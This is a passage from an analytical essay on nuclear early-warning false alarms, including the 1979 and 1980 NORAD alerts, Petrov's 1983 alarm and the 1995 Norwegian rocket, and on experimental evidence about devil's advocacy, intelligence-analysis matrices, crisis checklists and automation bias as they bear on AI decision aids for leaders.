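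| Chance of attack before any alarm | After one alarm | After a second, independent alarm | After a second alarm that reads the same corrupted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1% | about 99% | about 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 91% | over 99.99% | about 91% |

The last column assumes that the second system repeats the error of the first. It would then sound whether or not an attack was happening, so its agreement would add no information. Partial dependence also weakens the evidence. Suppose the second alarm shares just enough software with the first to sound falsely in 1 out of every 100 cases in which the first does. In the 1-in-1,000,000 case, the two alarms together would then give a chance of attack of just under 50%, compared with 99% for independent alarms. The people in the conference would see two systems in agreement either way, so the situations would look identical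 to them. Two AI systems that had learned from the same data could easily be dependent in this way.

A crisis can also make the alarm less reliable. Exercises, jamming and unusual movements may produce signals that are new to the system, the problem of novelty that Scharre raises. If false alarms became ten times as common, the 91% in the crisis case would fall to about 50%.

Radar and satellites cannot measure the prior probability of an attack. A prior of one in a million per hour corresponds to an attack about once in 114 years, and one in a thousand to an attack about every six weeks. Choosing between them is a political judgement about what a foreign government wants, how frightened it is and whether the present quarrel is worth a nuclear war to it. Two presidents could receive the same alarm and reasonably reach opposite conclusions because they disagreed about Moscow. A system that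 displays a single figure for the probability of attack already has such a judgement built into it.

If a week of vivid scenarios from synthetic foresight moved a leader's estimate of the danger from one in a million to one in a thousand, an alarm that would have put the estimate at 1% would instead put it at 91%, without any change in the sensors. An aid that mixed estimates of intent with warning data could cause a similar error less visibly by counting one alarm twice. The alarm would first raise the estimate of hostile intent from one in a million to about 1%. If the software then used that 1% as the prior and applied the same alarm again, the screen would show about 99%, the figure that two independent alarms would justify.

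## What past crises and false alarms show

According to the theory of vigilant decision-making, leaders who deliberate carefully get better results. Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, tested this on 19 crises that American presidents faced between 1945 and 1975. They searched historical accounts of each crisis for seven symptoms of defective decision-making. Five were the faults already described from Janis's work on groupthink, such as an incomplete survey of alternatives, and the other two were selective use of information and failure to plan for carrying out the choice or for setbacks. The more symptoms a president's decision-making showed, the more the outcome tended to harm US interests and the more likely it was to increase international conflict.

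With only nineteen cases, a correlation has to exceed about 0.46, on a scale that runs to 1, to pass the usual 5% threshold. Even a correlation that passed would not show that good procedure caused the good outcomes. An easy crisis may give a president time to consult widely and also be likely to end well whatever he does. Researchers who know that a crisis ended in a fiasco may also look harder for faults in the meetings that led to it, a complaint that critics had already made about Janis's case studies.

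Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, re-examined the Cuban missile crisis, the best documented of the 19 cases. He argued that new evidence made the study's sources look incomplete, and he questioned both its conclusions and its criteria for a good process. Janis had long presented the crisis as a model of group decision-making. If Kennedy's advisers had in fact neglected important options and objectives, then a flawed process preceded a good outcome in the model case. Herek, Janis and Huth (1989) replied in the same issue of the journal with *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*, an article on that case alone.

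Neither side could settle the general question by arguing about Cuba, because recoding one of the 19 cases would weaken a strong correlation but not necessarily remove it. The more serious worry is that the other 18 cases may have the same fault, since their records were thinner.

A later study, *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making* (Schafer and Crichlow, 2002), answers some of these objections. It covers 31 decisions made between 1975 and 1993, with 21 foreign policy experts assessing the outcomes. Group structure and information handling were both significantly related to national interests and to the level of conflict, while the situation itself mattered very little. This counts against the idea that easy crises explain the pattern. However, the researchers still had to judge each process from histories written after the outcome, and a president with six minutes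 could do very little of what either study measured.

### The Cuban missile crisis

On 16 October 1962, aides told President Kennedy that a U-2 spy plane had photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Kennedy secretly recorded that day's meetings, and on the tapes he and most of his advisers lean towards bombing the sites. If he had been forced to choose that afternoon, he would probably have bombed them. Over the next six days, his advisers drafted competing plans and argued over them, and an Air Force general told him that even a large air strike was not certain to destroy every missile. Kennedy then announced a naval quarantine instead.

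Kennedy's advisers deliberated for six days without learning the two facts that made the best case against bombing. Soviet forces in Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons that they could have used against an invasion, and there were about 40,000 Soviet troops on the island, several times the American estimate. The discussion still led the advisers to a safer option. A decision aid working from the same intelligence would have missed the same facts.

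People far from the White House decided some of the most dangerous moments of the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 without Moscow's permission, killing the pilot. Kennedy's advisers had agreed days earlier to bomb the responsible missile site if a U-2 was shot down, but Kennedy held back. The same day, another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace near Alaska, and American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. A fellow officer recalled, in an account published decades later, that the exhausted captain ordered his crew to ready the torpedo and that Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, helped talk him out of it. Other veterans remember the episode differently. False warnings of attack also occurred during the crisis, some involving the North American Aerospace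 Defense Command (NORAD), and the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) notes that these remained virtually unknown for many years.

Early accounts of the crisis contained much less of this. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* describes a first wave of writing that portrayed a heroic president making the Soviets back down, followed from the 1970s by insiders' memoirs that still claimed victory. Kennedy's private promise to remove American missiles from Turkey stayed secret for years. On 28 October, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba, but according to the Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, the crisis continued for some weeks, in greatly reduced form, over Soviet bombers and inspections. Anyone who judged Kennedy's meetings from the early literature would have been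 relying on an edited account, which makes Welch's complaint about sources hard to dismiss.

### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

Kennedy had days to decide what to do in the Cuban missile crisis, but a false alarm of missile attack allows only minutes, and duty officers use up most of them before any national leader hears of it.

| Alarm | What the system reported | What exposed the error | Who was in a position to doubt it | Time taken |
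|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 9 November 1979 | A mass attack, including over 200 missiles from submarines | Satellites and radars detected no launches | Duty officers at several command posts; NORAD's commander gave the formal assessment | First doubts within 1 minute; dismissal in under 6 minutes, or 8 in another account |
| United States, 3 June 1980 | 2 missiles from submarines, then more, then land-based missiles | Sensors detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern, and command posts saw different numbers | As in 1979 | "Within minutes" |
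| Soviet Union, 26 September 1983 | 1 American land-based missile, then 4 more | Too few missiles for a first strike; no confirmation from radar | The duty officer, who reported to his superiors | About 5 minutes, as he remembered it |
| Russia, 25 January 1995 | 1 missile rising off Norway | Its course led away from Russia | Warning staff, the military leadership and the president | Several minutes; accounts vary |

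The best record of the 1979 alarm is a top-secret explanation from Defence Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, which survives with a covering memorandum by a White House military aide, William Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. A test scenario had entered the live warning display at NORAD, and the system automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, as its designers intended. NORAD's own staff could not immediately tell that the attack was fake. Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed anomalies within a minute because some sensor data reached them without passing through NORAD's computers. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches to match the display, and the radars had detected no missiles from submarines.

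Stanford researcher Herbert Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that an AI system combining all the early-warning data in this incident would almost certainly have judged the attack real, because a realistic training tape supplies the data that a real attack would produce. That would be true of software that received only what NORAD's display received. But on Brown's account the test data never contaminated the direct feeds, so software with access to those feeds could in principle have found the same contradiction the officers did. A system that replaced the separate feeds with a single combined picture would have removed the evidence that exposed the error.

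Brown was too confident when he told Carter that NORAD had eliminated the possibility of a repeat by forbidding staff to connect the test computer without warning everyone concerned. A declassified report held by the National Security Archive describes two cases in which test data reached NORAD as real during tests that a general was overseeing. In one, an operator's error left a switch at the satellite station in Australia in the wrong position. Staff recognised both errors quickly. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, described a more convincing remedy in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). A separate test facility, which cost $16 million, took testing off the live system altogether.

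Five weeks before the November alarm, an officer had avoided a wider alert by not following procedure. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, told his superior, the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, that one West Coast radar had reported "with high confidence" a missile from a submarine that would land off Oregon. Technically, the duty officer should have called a conference with Brzezinski, Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. He held off because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had picked up part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. Following the checklist would have woken the country's leaders over space debris, but if the missile had been real, the officer's delay would have left them less time to respond.

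Faulty communications equipment caused the false alarm of 3 June 1980. At about 2:26 a.m., a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. According to Hart and Goldwater's report to the Senate, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), the command's staff phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The duty controller still sent bomber crews to start their engines, because his instructions were to alert them on any indication of attack. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles.

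By then all the command posts were convinced the data were wrong. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders, to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no attack. But calling the conference set off further precautions. The Pacific Command's flying command post prepared for take-off, and it left the ground after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat.

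Investigators traced the error to a chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD tested its communication lines by continuously sending messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random, and NORAD's staff had no display showing what they were sending. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that when NORAD's staff ran the system in the same configuration on 6 June to find the fault, the alarm recurred and some bomber crews started their engines again.

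The remedies made the checks more independent. NORAD changed the test message, gave its staff a display of outgoing warnings and added software to check that messages went out unaltered. Later in June, the Joint Chiefs ordered commands not to move forces or raise their readiness on computer-generated warnings unless direct sensor data confirmed the threat, according to a command history published by the National Security Archive. The order in effect required the comparison that officers had made on their own initiative.

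Hart and Goldwater thought checklists were essential in a real attack because everyone involved would be under pressure. But they doubted that anyone could write one for every scenario, and they asked whether the controllers could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of stray data. Staff trained to dismiss false alarms may mishandle such an attack, and none of these incidents tested whether they would.

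Their figures also show that uncertain warnings were routine. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, NORAD and the command posts held 147 conferences on possible threats to North America, or one every three to four days. Only four incidents led to a threat assessment conference, and one of those involved real Soviet missiles on a training launch. These four conferences averaged one every four and a half months, about three times the rate of false alarms in the earlier hypothetical example. GAO counted a fifth, on 6 June, but according to a White House memorandum written that day, the alarm stayed below that level. The next level, a missile attack conference with the president, had never been reached.

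### How close those alarms came to war

Officials differed on how serious the false warnings were. Hart and Goldwater wrote that "in no way" had the June incidents brought the United States close to nuclear war. GAO wrote in 1981 that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis", and testified four years later that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These claims are compatible, because a diplomatic crisis or a hasty take-off falls far short of a launch order. According to the records, fighters took off in 1979, bomber crews started their engines in 1980, and airborne command posts took off in both years. The records contain no sign that anyone asked Carter for a decision.

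Later accounts are often more dramatic than those written at the time. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says that US bomber and missile forces went on full alert in November 1979. But Brown told Carter that no American nuclear forces had gone on increased alert. Brown had an interest in reassuring the president, but he was writing in secret, within two weeks of the incident, to someone who could easily check, so his version deserves more weight.

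The best-known false-alarm story comes from Brzezinski, and Robert Gates, a former CIA director, repeated it in his memoirs. In Brzezinski's telling, Odom phoned him at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say it was a false alarm. Brzezinski did not wake his wife because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. Gates dates the calls to November 1979, but Kimball dates them to 3 June 1980. The June alarm began at 2:26 a.m., and a chip turning zeros into 2s could have produced the figure 2,200, though not 250. Odom's notes from the time have since cast doubt on Brzezinski's account, which may merge two alarms.

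A better argument that the alarms were dangerous comes from Scott Sagan of Stanford, whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises. He pointed out that officials might have been jumpier if the false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political confrontation. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter after the November alarm that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When journalists asked the Pentagon whether American precautions could set off a Soviet alert, an official said only that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

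### The Soviet alarm of 1983 and the Norwegian rocket

Neither of the two Russian cases has a public record comparable to Brown's memorandum. Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a satellite-warning centre near Moscow on 26 September 1983, and most of what outsiders know about the alarm that day comes from interviews he gave after the Soviet Union collapsed. The system reported one American missile and then four more. By his own account, Petrov told his superiors within about five minutes that the alarm was false. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

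Petrov judged the alarm false for several reasons. He thought the Americans would begin a war with far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The lack of radar confirmation proved little at that moment, because real missiles would still have been below the radars' horizon. His strongest reason, the small number of missiles, relied on a judgement about American strategy that he could not get from the satellite data. He would have lost that reason if the same fault had shown hundreds of missiles, as the American display did in 1979.

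Petrov had no power to launch anything or to cancel an alert. He could only tell his superiors what he believed, and they could have disagreed, so it is hard to establish the common claim that he single-handedly prevented a nuclear war. But if he had just passed on the computer's report, his superiors would have had one fewer reason to wait.

In 1995 Russian radars detected a research rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched from Norway's coast to study the northern lights. On radar it resembled a missile from a submarine. Norway had notified Moscow in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The warning went up to President Boris Yeltsin before tracking showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time.

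Of these four alarms, this is the only one known to have reached a head of state while it was in progress. How seriously Yeltsin considered retaliating is unclear, and some Russian commentators suspected him of making a show of the episode. The failure was an ordinary one, in which information held by one office did not reach another that needed it. A simple aid that compared radar tracks with notified launches might have helped more than any advice on how to respond.

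### A computer index of danger

The Soviet leadership also built an aid to help judge, over a longer period, whether the United States was preparing to attack. It was called RYAN, from the Russian words for nuclear missile attack. In a 1981 speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, told his officers that their main objective was "not to miss the military preparations of the enemy". The archive's blog, Unredacted (2014), reports that notes by the Stasi, the East German security service, show the KGB received funding for 300 new posts for this work.

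Some of the inputs came from officers abroad, who watched for listed signs of preparation. The Wilson Center Digital Archive has a KGB catalogue of such indicators from November 1984. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, later published instructions for the London station to watch for lights burning late in government offices and changes in the price paid to blood donors, although British donors were unpaid.

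The other part was a computer model, which Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* describes from a declassified American report. According to the report, the program used over 40,000 weighted elements. It set American strength at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it. Soviet officials reportedly treated 60 as the minimum for safety, on the theory that a weaker country invited a surprise attack. The score depended on weights that people had chosen. The link between a low score and an American attack was also an assumption, since the United States could have grown richer and stronger without intending to attack.

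The reporting rules made matters worse. Jones explains in *Forecasting Nuclear War* that officers had to report alarming information "even if they themselves were skeptical of it". These reports alarmed Moscow, which then demanded more, a pattern Gordievsky called a vicious circle.

Reports that officers have to send whether or not an attack is coming should not change the estimated odds of attack, and neither should a second alarm that repeats the first one's error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that headquarters started with odds of 1 to 10,000 and wrongly doubled them after every report. Ten reports would multiply the odds by 1,024 and raise the estimated chance of attack to about 9%. Fourteen would raise it to about 62%, although nothing had happened in Washington.

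How frightened the Soviet leadership became is still disputed. An American intelligence estimate of 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict. Soviet papers published since then at least partly contradict this. The National Security Archive finds that senior figures in intelligence, the armed forces and the Politburo feared a Western first strike in 1983 "to varying degrees". The papers are good evidence of fear and of the orders that followed from it, but weaker evidence that anyone was about to launch, or that the computer score, rather than NATO exercises and new American missiles, caused the fear. The Stasi notes hint at concern in both services at the time about a lack of "clear-headedness" over RYAN. The work continued, and the Stasi's *Report on Development and Achieved State of Work Regarding Early Recognition* (1986) was still recording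 its progress three years after the scare.

### The limits of the record

No false alarm has led to a nuclear strike, but there have been too few serious ones to give much confidence that the human safeguards work. If each of the four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980 had carried a 50% chance of disaster, all four would still have ended safely about 6% of the time. Nobody believes the risk was that high, but the evidence for a lower risk comes from the details of what officers saw and did. The 147 lower-level conferences add little evidence because most of them never came near a decision about nuclear weapons.

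Survival and secrecy also affect which cases historians can study. The record contains no alarm that ended in nuclear war, partly because such a war might have left no archive and no historians to compare it with the others. American alarms are prominent partly because the United States has released documents about them, while any Chinese, Indian and Pakistani incidents remain largely hidden.

Many of the most persuasive details come from memory. The public learned of Arkhipov's intervention, Petrov's five minutes and Brzezinski's telephone call years after the events, from people who were there or who had heard the story from them. Historians have compared Brzezinski's story with notes made at the time and found reason to doubt it.

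## Experiments on structured methods of deciding

Historical cases cannot establish whether good procedure causes good decisions, partly because groups such as Kennedy's advisers were not randomly assigned their procedures. Experimenters can assign procedures at random, and they have tested structured methods on business cases, intelligence puzzles and simulated medical emergencies. None of these tasks involved nuclear weapons, and many of the participants were students or trainees. The experiments are still useful because they distinguish whether a method makes people consider more from whether it makes them right more often, two effects that supporters of decision aids tend to conflate.

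### Assigned critics and sincere dissenters

Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry, two of the oldest methods, build disagreement into a meeting. In devil's advocacy, an assigned critic challenges the proposed plan. In dialectical inquiry, the critic also proposes a rival plan, and the group debates both. Experimenters often compare these methods with the "expert approach", which *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* defines as basing strategy on analyses and proposals by staff experts. A president who picks an option after a briefing from the head of Strategic Command is using something very like the expert approach.

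*Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, by Valacich and Schwenk, reports that both methods improved on the expert approach in past research. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the earlier experiments was more favourable to devil's advocacy. *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviewed 52 studies from five decades and found that the experiments favoured devil's advocacy, while the case and field studies supported dialectical inquiry. The experimental groups were mostly students without a leader, whereas the field studies involved practising managers and their bosses. The field studies therefore look more like a government, but case studies are weaker evidence of cause. A critic who sways a group of students may have much less effect on a president who has already chosen.

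An assigned critic also seems to be a poor substitute for someone who really disagrees. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes one of her experiments, in which participants discussed by computer how much money an injured person should receive. All the participants favoured a low sum, and the experimenters had scripted every message they saw from other group members. For some participants, one member appeared to argue for a high sum out of conviction. For others, that member made the same arguments because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Participants who faced the sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who faced the devil's advocate produced more thoughts in defence of their original view.

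*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether the critic's real opinion made a difference. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and one member, an accomplice, typed the same objections in every condition. The accomplice appeared as a sincere dissenter in some groups and as a devil's advocate in others. Some groups with a devil's advocate did not know the advocate's own opinion, some knew that the advocate privately agreed with the majority, and some knew that the advocate believed the objections. The sincere dissenter improved both the number and the quality of the solutions that participants wrote down afterwards, but no version of the devil's advocate improved either.

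These experiments measured thoughts and ideas, so they do not show that sincere dissent leads to correct decisions. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) provides some support from outside the student population. In that study, 201 employees and managers worked in groups of three. Groups whose members began with different preferences were less likely to look only for information that supported the favoured option. Real disagreement did more to prevent this than devil's advocacy, and the groups' confidence was an important part of the explanation.

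When a leader's staff tell a language model to object, everybody in the room knows that it is an assigned critic. If Nemeth's result extends to machines, which her experiments did not test, the model's objections might leave a president more convinced of the original plan. But her experiments held the arguments constant, so they measured only the effect of the speaker's role. A language model might contribute an objection that nobody in the group had thought of, and the experiments could not measure the value of that. Staff could use a model to look for such objections while they draft options, and then find an official who is persuaded by one and willing to defend it.

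Dissent also takes time. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Those using devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than those using dialectical inquiry but took longer to write their plans. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth praises an investment company whose staff, after deciding to buy a stock, spend several days writing a memorandum on why the decision is wrong. She considers this close to authentic dissent. No one could write such a memorandum during a missile alarm, but war planners could write one for each strike option in peacetime and keep it in the same folder as the option.

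### Weighing evidence in a matrix

The analysis of competing hypotheses is one of the best-known structured methods used by intelligence agencies. It is meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The analyst draws a matrix with hypotheses as columns and evidence as rows, and rates each piece of evidence from −2 (highly inconsistent with the hypothesis) to +2 (highly consistent). The analyst then adds up only the negative ratings and chooses the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

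That rule can give odd results. Suppose three reports strongly fit a missile attack (+2 each) and a fourth strongly conflicts with it (−2). The rival hypothesis, a computer fault, is neutral on the first three reports and conflicts slightly with the fourth (−1). Only the negative scores count, so the fault (−1) ranks above the attack (−2) despite the three reports that point to an attack. The rule favors vague hypotheses, because they predict so little that hardly any evidence can contradict them.

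Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested the method on 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months in the job. They randomly chose half to receive a half-day of training and use the method. The others worked however they liked. Everyone judged which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, given each tribe's share of the population and 12 clues, such as the languages he spoke.

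| What the analysts did | With the method | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 pieces of evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how well the evidence separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how sensitive their conclusion was to changed assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
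| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The smaller totals leave out analysts whose papers did not show enough to judge. The trained group did better on all of the first three rows, which record kinds of careful work. There is little sign that the method made analysts look for contrary evidence, since the trained analysts listed about as many future developments that could confirm their conclusion (22) as could disconfirm it (19). The experiment does show that a method can make analysts look more thorough without making them noticeably more accurate. The trained group chose the right tribe hardly more often than the others, and guessing would have been right a quarter of the time. With groups this small, the 95% margin of error for the difference runs from about 24 percentage points worse to 29 points better, so the experiment can't exclude a real benefit.

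The fourth row suggests one reason. Assuming the clues were independent, the correct probabilities were 46% for a tribe called Conda, 31% for Dengo, 15% for Bango and 8% for Acanda. Conda made up 30% of the population and Acanda 5%. Dividing each probability by the tribe's share gives about 1.5 for Conda and 1.6 for Acanda, so the clues fitted both about equally well, and Conda was more probable only because it was larger. The population shares are the prior probabilities in this puzzle, and the method has no step for using them. In a missile warning, leaving out the prior would be a far more serious error, because it can move the chance of a real attack from 1% to 91%, as in the earlier hypothetical alarm.

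The trained analysts did not follow the method closely either. Only five of the 25 relied solely on inconsistent evidence, as the rule requires, and most added up the evidence for and against. This was sensible, since it kept information that the rule discards. But an organisation auditing their matrices would have believed they were using the official method.

The researchers also asked the same analysts to estimate the probability of each tribe. The four estimates should have added up to 100%, but the average total was 154% for untrained analysts and 177% for those trained in the method. The trained analysts were much better at judging which clues were useful (a correlation of 0.68 with an objective measure, against 0.17), but their probabilities were no more accurate. Their average error was 26 percentage points, compared with 21 in the untrained group, a difference that could easily be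 due to chance.

A simple correction helped much more. If an analyst's four probabilities add up to too much, the correction takes an equal share of the excess from each:

corrected probability = stated probability − (sum of the four − 1) ÷ 4

An analyst who answered 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, which sum to 1.8, would get corrected answers of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. If a result would be negative, the calculation needs an extra step. Across all 50 analysts, the correction cut the average error from 23 percentage points to 15, and averaging everyone's corrected answers cut it to 9. Most of the gain from averaging came from the first three people.

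Some of this improvement is purely arithmetical, since the same correction reduced the error of randomly generated answers from 33 points to 21. But averaging also brought the analysts' ranking of the tribes closer to the right order, which it could not do for random answers, so the analysts had some knowledge to pool. The correction works only with a complete list of mutually exclusive hypotheses. Averaging cannot remove an error that everybody shares, so if three officers read the same corrupted display, their answers would be consistent but the average would still be wrong.

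Training in forecasting has a better record than the matrix. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports on four years of tournaments, sponsored by the US intelligence community, in which people put probabilities on geopolitical events. Less than an hour of training improved their accuracy by 6 to 11% over the control group, as measured by the Brier score. This score averages the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Practice also improved accuracy. Tournament forecasters learn how each question turned out, but nuclear warning staff can get this feedback only on false alarms, not on attacks.

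### Checklists in emergencies that last minutes

Medical emergencies come closer to the time pressure of a missile warning, and structured methods have had their most impressive results there. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality supported the development of 12 checklists for operating-room crises such as cardiac arrest. Teams from three institutions tested them in a randomised trial, according to the agency's project report (AHRQ, 2024). Seventeen teams handled 106 simulated crises, about half with the checklists and half from memory. They missed 6% of the critical steps with a checklist and 23% without one, and every team did better with the checklists.

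*Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* cites similar results from other simulated wards. Checklists raised the number of key items that staff performed from 7 to 9 in an intensive care unit, and a written aid cut omitted steps from 33% to 10% in a surgical ward. Written steps probably help because stress affects attention and recall. These results are the best experimental support for the claim that an aid can help people perform steps they would overlook under stress.

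The most informative trial of how such aids work took place in four Swedish emergency departments. Dryver, Lundager Forberg and colleagues (2021), in *Medical crisis checklists in the emergency department*, ran 76 simulations with 41 teams during their normal shifts, half of them with a checklist on a large screen. Each team had at most 15 minutes to treat a manikin for a crisis such as septic shock or poisoning. The median team performed 85.7% of the indicated interventions with a checklist and 38.8% without. Teams without one could use pocketbooks and the internet, and they used their usual aids in 26 of 38 simulations, so the comparison was not with memory alone.

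The checklists helped mainly with the less familiar treatments. In all but three of the 76 simulations, the doctors ordered the standard first treatments for the condition. They had more trouble knowing what to do next when those treatments failed. Twelve simulations without a checklist ended because the team had run out of ideas, compared with four with a checklist. The checklists did not make the simulations significantly longer, and the benefit did not depend on how experienced the senior doctor or nurse was.

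Dryver and colleagues made the diagnosis obvious from the start, told the teams that it would be, and had an investigator open the right checklist. They scored the teams on performing the indicated treatments, not on choosing between competing diagnoses. That was reasonable for a study of treatment, but it leaves out the hardest part of handling a missile warning, which is finding out whether there is an attack at all. An officer who opens a checklist headed "missile attack" has already partly decided that there is one.

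Most staff in the Swedish trial said they would use the checklist in a similar real case, and 97% of participants in the operating-room trial would want one used if they were the patient. These answers are encouraging but may not predict behaviour well. Siddiqui, Ng and colleagues (2019) observe in *Impact of Critical Event Checklists on Anaesthetist Performance* that people often fail to use such aids consistently even when they are available.

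### Interfaces that require a judgment first

A checklist tells people what to do, whereas an AI adviser usually tells them what to conclude, which raises the problem of automation bias. Some designers have tried to reduce this bias by changing when the advice appears. Their approach draws on "cognitive forcing", a term from medicine for interrupting a doctor's quick judgment to make room for a slower one. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied it to AI advice in an experiment where 199 online participants had to choose healthier ingredients for meals, with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong.

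The experiment tested three ways of presenting an AI's suggestion. In the first, participants chose an answer before seeing the suggestion and could then change it. In the second, they had to wait for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they asked. Participants followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this overreliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than those who do not, which fits Johnson's expectation that leaders of different temperaments will handle the same machine advice differently.

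The unpopularity matters because a president or a general can order the staff to remove a feature that slows things down. Requiring leaders to judge first also carries a risk, because a leader who has said "this is an attack" in front of advisers may find it hard to take that back when the software's estimate differs. It therefore seems safer to apply the requirement to warning officers instead, who would record their own assessment of the raw sensor data before the software shows its estimate. The officers who showed that the 1979 alarm was false had that kind of separate access to the data. The written record would also let investigators see afterwards how far the software's estimate had changed each officer's assessment.

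### What a leader with minutes could use

Much of this research concerns methods that no president could use during a missile alarm. The analysts' session on the tribes took a morning or an afternoon, and Nemeth's participants had eight rounds of discussion. These methods are suited to drafting options in peacetime, or to a crisis like the one over Cuba, where Kennedy had six days. Even with that much time, the evidence favours advisers who sincerely disagree over an official assigned to argue the other side, which supports George's idea of drawing advocates from different organisations. An emergency conference will include someone who believes in waiting only if that person is already on the list of participants.

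Short written aids are more promising for use during the six minutes, provided they cover steps that people already know to be right. A checklist could remind staff to phone the sensor sites and confirm the defence secretary is on the line. The medical trials make it plausible that frightened, competent people would forget such steps without a checklist, but they give no reason to think one would help a president judge what Moscow intends.

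The situation named in a checklist's heading would strongly affect which steps come first. In June 1980, Strategic Air Command's instructions called for an alert before anyone had confirmed the attack. A checklist for an unverified warning would start with the checks that can tell an attack from a fault, and would reach the options for retaliation later. These checks might delay a response by a minute or more. Experimenters could measure that delay, and the number of false alarms that officers caught, by running realistic drills with and without the checklist. Some drills would need to simulate a real attack, because a checklist that made officers dismiss every warning would get a perfect score on the false ones.

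Such drills would still not reproduce the fear of a real crisis or the irreversibility of the decision. A resuscitation team can see within minutes whether a treatment is working and try something else, but a president cannot reverse a launch. A president who waits would learn whether the warning was false only when the warheads were due to arrive.

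## Experiments on people who receive machine advice

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment using a simulated flight task. Some participants had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions, while others had only the instruments. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and participants who had it did worse at monitoring than those who didn't. The experiment became a standard demonstration of automation bias, or undue trust in a machine's output.

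The bias leads people to make errors of commission, in which they act on a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no alert (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*). An officer at a warning centre would make an error of commission by reporting an attack that appeared on the display when the sensor feeds showed none. An officer who overlooked a real missile track because the software had not flagged it would make an error of omission.

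People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, when they reject a machine's advice in favour of their own judgement, sometimes despite evidence that the machine is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected what it showed. Training people to doubt a machine could reduce automation bias but increase algorithm aversion, so a good experiment should measure both.

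### A false warning about North Korea

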